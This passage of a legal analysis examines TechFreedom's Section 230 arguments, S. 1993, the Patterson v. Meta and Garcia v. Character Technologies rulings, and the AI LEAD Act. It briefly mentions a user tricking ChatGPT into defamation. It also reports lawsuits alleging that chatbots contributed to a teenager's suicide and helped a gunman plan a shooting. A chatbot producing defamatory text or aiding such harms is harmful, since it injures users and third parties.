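TechFreedom's letter cited a Texas bill of March 2023 that would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion pills and made websites liable for letting Texans see such material. Section 230 would have blocked its enforcement against sites that merely host what users write. Under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced such a law against a service that offered AI tools or used them to moderate content, and TechFreedom expected other states to target LGBTQ content or hate speech. The First Amendment would still have been an obstacle to many such laws, but services would have had to challenge them one by one on constitutional grounds, which is slower and less certain than invoking Section 230.

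The letter also objected that S. 1993 withdrew immunity from providers but not from users. It said someone who tricked ChatGPT into defaming a neighbour could repost the result and be immune, while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. This is its weakest example, because a person who engineers a libel is at least partly responsible for creating it and so would probably not be immune anyway. An innocent user who reposted the answer would be immune, but the law already gives such users immunity for reposts of any kind.

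The objection about moderation is more serious. Courts use (c)(1) to dismiss most suits over removed posts. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California held in Ryan v. X Corp. (2024) that a platform keeps this protection when it moderates with AI. S. 1993 would have reversed that result and left platforms with (c)(2)(A), which requires them to show good faith. Good faith is a question of fact that a judge can seldom settle before discovery, and the letter raised the question of how anyone would establish the good faith of an AI. A platform could have avoided the problem by going back to human moderators or older software, but that was not what the sponsors wanted.

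Losing an early motion has since become more serious for defendants in the Ninth Circuit. In August 2026 the court held in California v. Meta that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 immunity, as Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. A plaintiff who plausibly alleged that AI was involved could now put a defendant through most of a lawsuit before a higher court considered whether the defendant was immune.

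### What a narrower bill would fix

A narrower bill could have removed immunity only for content that a service's own model wrote, and only where the model supplied what made the content unlawful. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, drew a similar line for the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he accepted that Section 230 may still protect a platform that hosts its users' AI-generated posts, but not a company for its own model's output.

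That change would meet most of the letter's objections. The company that made the musician's tool would keep its immunity, because the musician wrote the lyrics. A site would also keep its immunity if its users had accepted a spelling correction, or if it used AI to rank or remove posts. A platform would lose protection for a removal notice in which its AI falsely called a user a fraudster, but that notice would be the platform's own statement.

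Search suggestions are a harder case. In Obado v. Magedson, a court protected a search engine whose autocomplete had paired a man's name with damaging terms, because the pairing reflected what other people had written and searched for. It would be debatable whether a newer model suggesting the same words was repeating other people's content or producing its own. Shared authorship would also remain a problem. If the musician asks for "a song about my crooked landlord" and the model invents a bribe, both have contributed, and plaintiffs could still use the uncertainty about authorship to get past a motion to dismiss, as they did in Bouck.

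The narrower bill would do least to prevent state censorship. To cover libel, its exception to Section 230 immunity would have to cover state law, so Texas could still try to punish a company whose chatbot explained how to get abortion pills. Congress could limit the exception to long-established claims such as defamation, but neither S. 1993 nor the letter proposed that.

### Cruz's objection and the bills since

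The coalition wrote when it did because Senator Josh Hawley was about to "hotline" the bill, meaning ask every senator's office whether it objected to passing it without a vote. On 13 December 2023 he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, refused it, according to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), published by Hawley's office. There was no roll-call vote, so the episode does not show how many senators supported the bill. It expired with that Congress in January 2025.

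No later bill has simply repeated the 2023 bill. The Deepfake Liability Act, which a House member introduced on 1 December 2025, would amend Section 230 to combat cyberstalking and violations of intimate privacy. Congress Docket's *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) records no step after its referral to committee that day. The act addresses the 2023 sponsors' main example but does not try to cover all generative AI. By contrast, Representative Patronis's office's *To repeal section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2026) would abolish Section 230 altogether. Cruz said at the March 2026 hearing that he opposes full repeal because he expects platforms to censor more to avoid lawsuits, according to Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children’s Safety*. TechFreedom had made much the same prediction in its Gonzalez brief.

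Carson urged Congress to pass a bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, saying it would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. Carson was probably referring to their AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. The coalition's letter addressed only S. 1993, and several of its objections depend on that bill's wording, so the letter does not establish TechFreedom's opinion of any of these proposals.

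## Product liability claims over platform features and chatbots

Without waiting for Congress to change Section 230, many plaintiffs have sued technology companies as makers of defective products, first over social media and more recently over chatbots. TechFreedom opposed this approach in Patterson v. Meta, a set of lawsuits over a mass shooting. On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, an 18-year-old white supremacist, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies, alleging that their platforms had addicted and radicalised him.

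### Why plaintiffs plead a design defect

A suit that blames a platform for its users' posts usually fails under Section 230, as M.P. v. Meta did. A design claim relies on a manufacturer's duty to make a reasonably safe product and to warn of dangers it knows about, rather than on a publisher's duty not to spread unlawful material.

The leading example is Lemmon v. Snap, a 2021 Ninth Circuit case. Gupta Wessler LLP's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), written for some of the Buffalo plaintiffs, discusses it at length. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photograph, and it rewarded frequent use with trophies and streaks. Teenagers made a game of reaching 100 miles per hour. The parents of two children who died in a high-speed crash sued, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim because Snap could have removed the filter without editing or deleting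 anything its users posted.

Plaintiffs also hope to avoid the First Amendment, which generally protects ideas but not, for example, the lack of an age check. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss the Buffalo plaintiffs' suits, relying on Section 230 and the First Amendment together, as Goldman recounts in *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. The majority described the companies' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because Section 230 protected them if the content was other people's and the First Amendment protected them if it was their own expression.

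### TechFreedom's brief in Patterson v. Meta

The plaintiffs took the case to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, where TechFreedom (2026) filed a brief for the companies on 31 July. The brief argues only Section 230. It opens with Don Quixote, who lost his wits from reading too much, and describes later panics over novels, comic books, television and video games. That history is a good reason to demand evidence of harm, but it doesn't affect what Section 230 means. The platforms also differ from Don Quixote's books because they record how long a user lingers on each item in order to choose the next one.

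TechFreedom's first main argument is that the features at issue are publishing decisions. Autoplay sets how fast content arrives, infinite scroll sets how much arrives, and notifications highlight selected content. In the brief, TechFreedom extends Barthold's earlier comparison with a newspaper's front page and asks what in Section 230 would let a judge protect a magazine's cover headlines but not a phone notification.

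TechFreedom's main authority is Force v. Facebook. The plaintiffs in that case, victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives, said that Facebook's algorithms suggested whatever would keep people on the site longest. The Second Circuit answered that withdrawing protection from a website for becoming especially good at publishing would turn Section 230 "upside down." TechFreedom says the Buffalo plaintiffs are making the same complaint.

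But the plaintiffs in Force objected to terrorist material reaching people who might act on it, not to compulsive use. The brief cites a closer precedent, Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard. In 2025, a federal trial court in Illinois barred the addiction claims in that case against a video game platform, reasoning that they depended on how content affected users.

TechFreedom's second argument is that the features cannot addict anyone without content. If every post were a string of random letters and every video showed paint drying, nobody would keep watching or become addicted. TechFreedom calls the features without content "useless shells" and concludes that a claim about the features is really a claim about the content.

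This thought experiment shows that the harm requires content, but design could still contribute to it. A car's accelerator does nothing without fuel, yet the manufacturer is liable if a defective accelerator sticks. Suppose a teenager would watch videos for half an hour if the app paused between them, but watches for three hours because it doesn't. The videos are equally interesting in both cases, so the design accounts for the difference.

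The first argument is harder to answer, because deciding how much to show and when is an ordinary part of publishing. But it doesn't cover the plaintiffs' other complaints, which were about missing age checks, weak parental controls, a lack of warnings and obstacles to deleting an account. Making an account hard to delete doesn't involve displaying anyone's post, and TechFreedom's brief does not explain why Section 230 would protect it.

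### The plaintiffs' answer

The plaintiffs said that the platforms were addictive regardless of the content they showed. Their brief compares the platforms to slot machines, which keep people playing by paying out unpredictably. It quotes Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an addict and regretted spending years of his life online. None of the proposed remedies, which included limits on session length, fewer notifications and a feed that ends, would have required a company to alter a user's post.

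The brief also argues that Section 230 would not bar the claims even if content helped cause the harm. Almost everything a social media company does involves publishing content, so a rule that barred every claim involving content would bar nearly all claims against it. The brief gives the example of a platform that promises not to publish false information and then publishes some. Section 230 blocks a defamation suit, but a customer can sue for breach of contract on the same facts because the duty comes from the promise.

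The plaintiffs also asked the court to reject Zeran and hold that Section 230 does not cover harm a company causes knowingly. Few courts have accepted this, and the argument about duties is more persuasive.

TechFreedom's claim that the plaintiffs were really objecting to speech is more convincing in this case than in one where somebody sues over their own addiction. The complaints listed "overexposure to hate speech" and "indoctrination" among the harms. An endless feed of cooking videos might have left Gendron sleepless and isolated, but it would not have taught him a racist conspiracy theory.

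Juries have begun to hear cases of that second kind. In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. TechFreedom makes essentially the same argument.

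### How the appeal ended

The New York Court of Appeals listed three questions for argument in September 2026: whether social media platforms are products, whether Section 230 bars the claims, and whether the First Amendment does. The court ruled 4–3 for the companies on 23 November (Peltz 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, Associated Press). It left most of those questions open.

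The majority's unsigned, six-paragraph opinion held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that design choices by Meta, Google and Reddit caused the shooting, because Gendron's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". It upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230, but only because the plaintiffs had never specified those services' addictive features. A footnote limits the causation ruling to the case's unusual facts, in which the features allegedly harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs directly. In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, Goldman (2026) concludes that every legal doctrine would still be open to argument in an ordinary addiction case.

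Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products", and she had little doubt that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to young users' mental health. Four of the seven judges were therefore receptive to the kind of claim TechFreedom wanted the court to rule out.

Halligan made one point resembling TechFreedom's, that the plaintiffs themselves treated content as a necessary link between the platforms and the shooting. But she used it to show that the causal connection was weak, not that the companies were immune. Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the dissenters, would have let juries decide whether the prevalence of mass shootings had put the companies on notice, according to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

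The court reached the result TechFreedom wanted, but for different reasons. TechFreedom's brief had again cited the Supreme Court's silence in Gonzalez as proof that nobody can draw a workable line, and Patterson is now a second case in which a court found a different flaw in the complaint. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said they were assessing their options. They probably have few, because the ruling on Meta, Google and Reddit rests on New York's law of causation, which the US Supreme Court does not review.

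### Garcia v. Character Technologies

On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida issued the first major ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had used Character A.I., an app for talking with AI characters, for less than a year. Garcia alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that his mental health had declined sharply.

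The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output. Section 230 played no part in the ruling. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the court let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects were that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content, had no reporting mechanism, and gave its characters human mannerisms.

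The first three fit the court's distinction, since a company can check a user's age without changing what any character says. Human mannerisms fit it badly because a text character has mannerisms only through its words, so a claim that it seemed too human is at least partly a claim about expression.

The court reasoned that even if conversations had harmed the boy, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", so the case was about design. In Patterson, TechFreedom argues instead that the case is about content, because the features could do no harm without it. Both premises can be true, so neither is enough to classify the claim.

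Google argued that the app contained no Google components. The court allowed the claims against Google as a component-part maker because Garcia alleged that it had contributed intellectual property and AI technology and had given Character Technologies access to essential infrastructure. If other courts follow this ruling, a company that supplies a model could face suits over someone else's chatbot.

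The court declined at that stage to treat the output as speech protected by the First Amendment, saying the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, urged the court to let the defendants appeal immediately, arguing that words are still speech when a model produces them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

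### Would TechFreedom's argument protect a chatbot?

TechFreedom's brief in Patterson is about posts and videos made by users. TechFreedom does not extend its reasoning to chatbots in the brief, so doing so is an inference.

TechFreedom says that courts cannot separate a feature from the content it delivers, and that Section 230 protects the feature because the content is a third party's. For chatbots, this argument would probably hurt the company's defense, because the answers come from the company's own model. If Section 230 does not protect the answers, and the feature is inseparable from them, it does not protect the feature either. Section 230 might still protect the company if a user supplied the harmful part, for instance by writing instructions for an abusive character that the model merely followed.

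The argument is stronger under the First Amendment. If a chatbot's manner is inseparable from its words, a court that orders a company to make the chatbot less affectionate is regulating those words. Users also have an interest in reading the chatbot's answers, whether or not a chatbot can have rights.

A chatbot company may have a better free-speech claim than a social network. In August 2026 a federal judge in California rejected a First Amendment challenge by Meta, Google and TikTok to a state law on addictive feeds. According to Crowell & Moring, he reasoned that their algorithms promote users' speech, not the platforms' own. That reasoning would not apply to a company whose model writes every word. But if the company claimed those words as its own expression, it would have to give up most of any argument that they came from "another" under Section 230.

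Even then, the First Amendment would not defeat every claim. Companies are liable for some kinds of speech, such as libel, and requirements to check ages or provide a reporting button regulate what a chatbot says only indirectly, if at all. The First Amendment is more likely to defeat claims about a chatbot's personality or opinions. It is therefore likely to protect chatbot companies from some design claims, but unlikely to give them the general immunity that TechFreedom sought for platforms in Patterson.

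Some pending suits may test these limits. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

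The Patterson ruling does not bind Florida courts, but OpenAI could make a similar argument about causation. The alleged connection is closer, though, because helping someone plan an attack contributes to it more directly than addicting him to his phone does. Causation would be a different question again if the user were the person harmed. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

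### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to do so, the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), on 29 September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court over harm from AI systems.

A developer would be liable for careless design, failing to give adequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or distributing a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. Liability for the last would be strict. Design includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not escape liability by arguing that nobody had programmed the harmful behaviour.

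To prove negligent design, a plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The bill does not expressly apply this requirement to strict liability claims, so plaintiffs would try to avoid it by pleading strict liability. A plaintiff claiming failure to warn would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers would not have to warn adults of obvious dangers, but courts would presume that a danger was not obvious to anyone under 18.

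The bill would impose less liability on deployers, those who use or operate an AI system, than on developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and caused harm. It could also be held liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer once a solvent developer was a party to the case. A hospital that used a diagnostic model as intended would therefore usually avoid liability, but one that retrained the model for an unapproved purpose might not.

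The definition of an AI system would include YouTube's recommendations as well as ChatGPT, because it covers software that facilitates "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions" by algorithmic methods. Strict liability would also extend to reasonably foreseeable misuse, contrary to the 2023 coalition letter's view that users are to blame for misuse.

One of the bill's findings is that it would create liability "without implicating expressive speech". That is doubtful, since the harms the bill covers include emotional distress and damage to reputation, which a chatbot causes mainly through words. The finding would not stop a company from raising a First Amendment defense.

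Supporters see the bill mainly as an incentive for safer design. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin accused companies of designing chatbots to protect profits rather than users. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) argued that liability makes companies consider safety throughout development, not only after something goes wrong. The Center for Humane Technology adds in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that consumers have no clear path to accountability. Garcia suggests they have some path under state law, but it is uncertain and may vary by state.

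The bill would not fully remove that variation. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so companies could still face stricter rules in some states. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes opponents' argument that uncertain liability would deter start-ups. NetChoice (2026), opposing a similar bill in Illinois, argued that AI systems are not products in the relevant sense and that existing fraud and negligence law is enough. Negligence law covers careless developers, but when the company holds the evidence, plaintiffs may struggle to prove carelessness, which strict liability would not require.

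TechFreedom appears to have published no position on the AI LEAD Act. ModernAction's tracking page for the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, lists no action after the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
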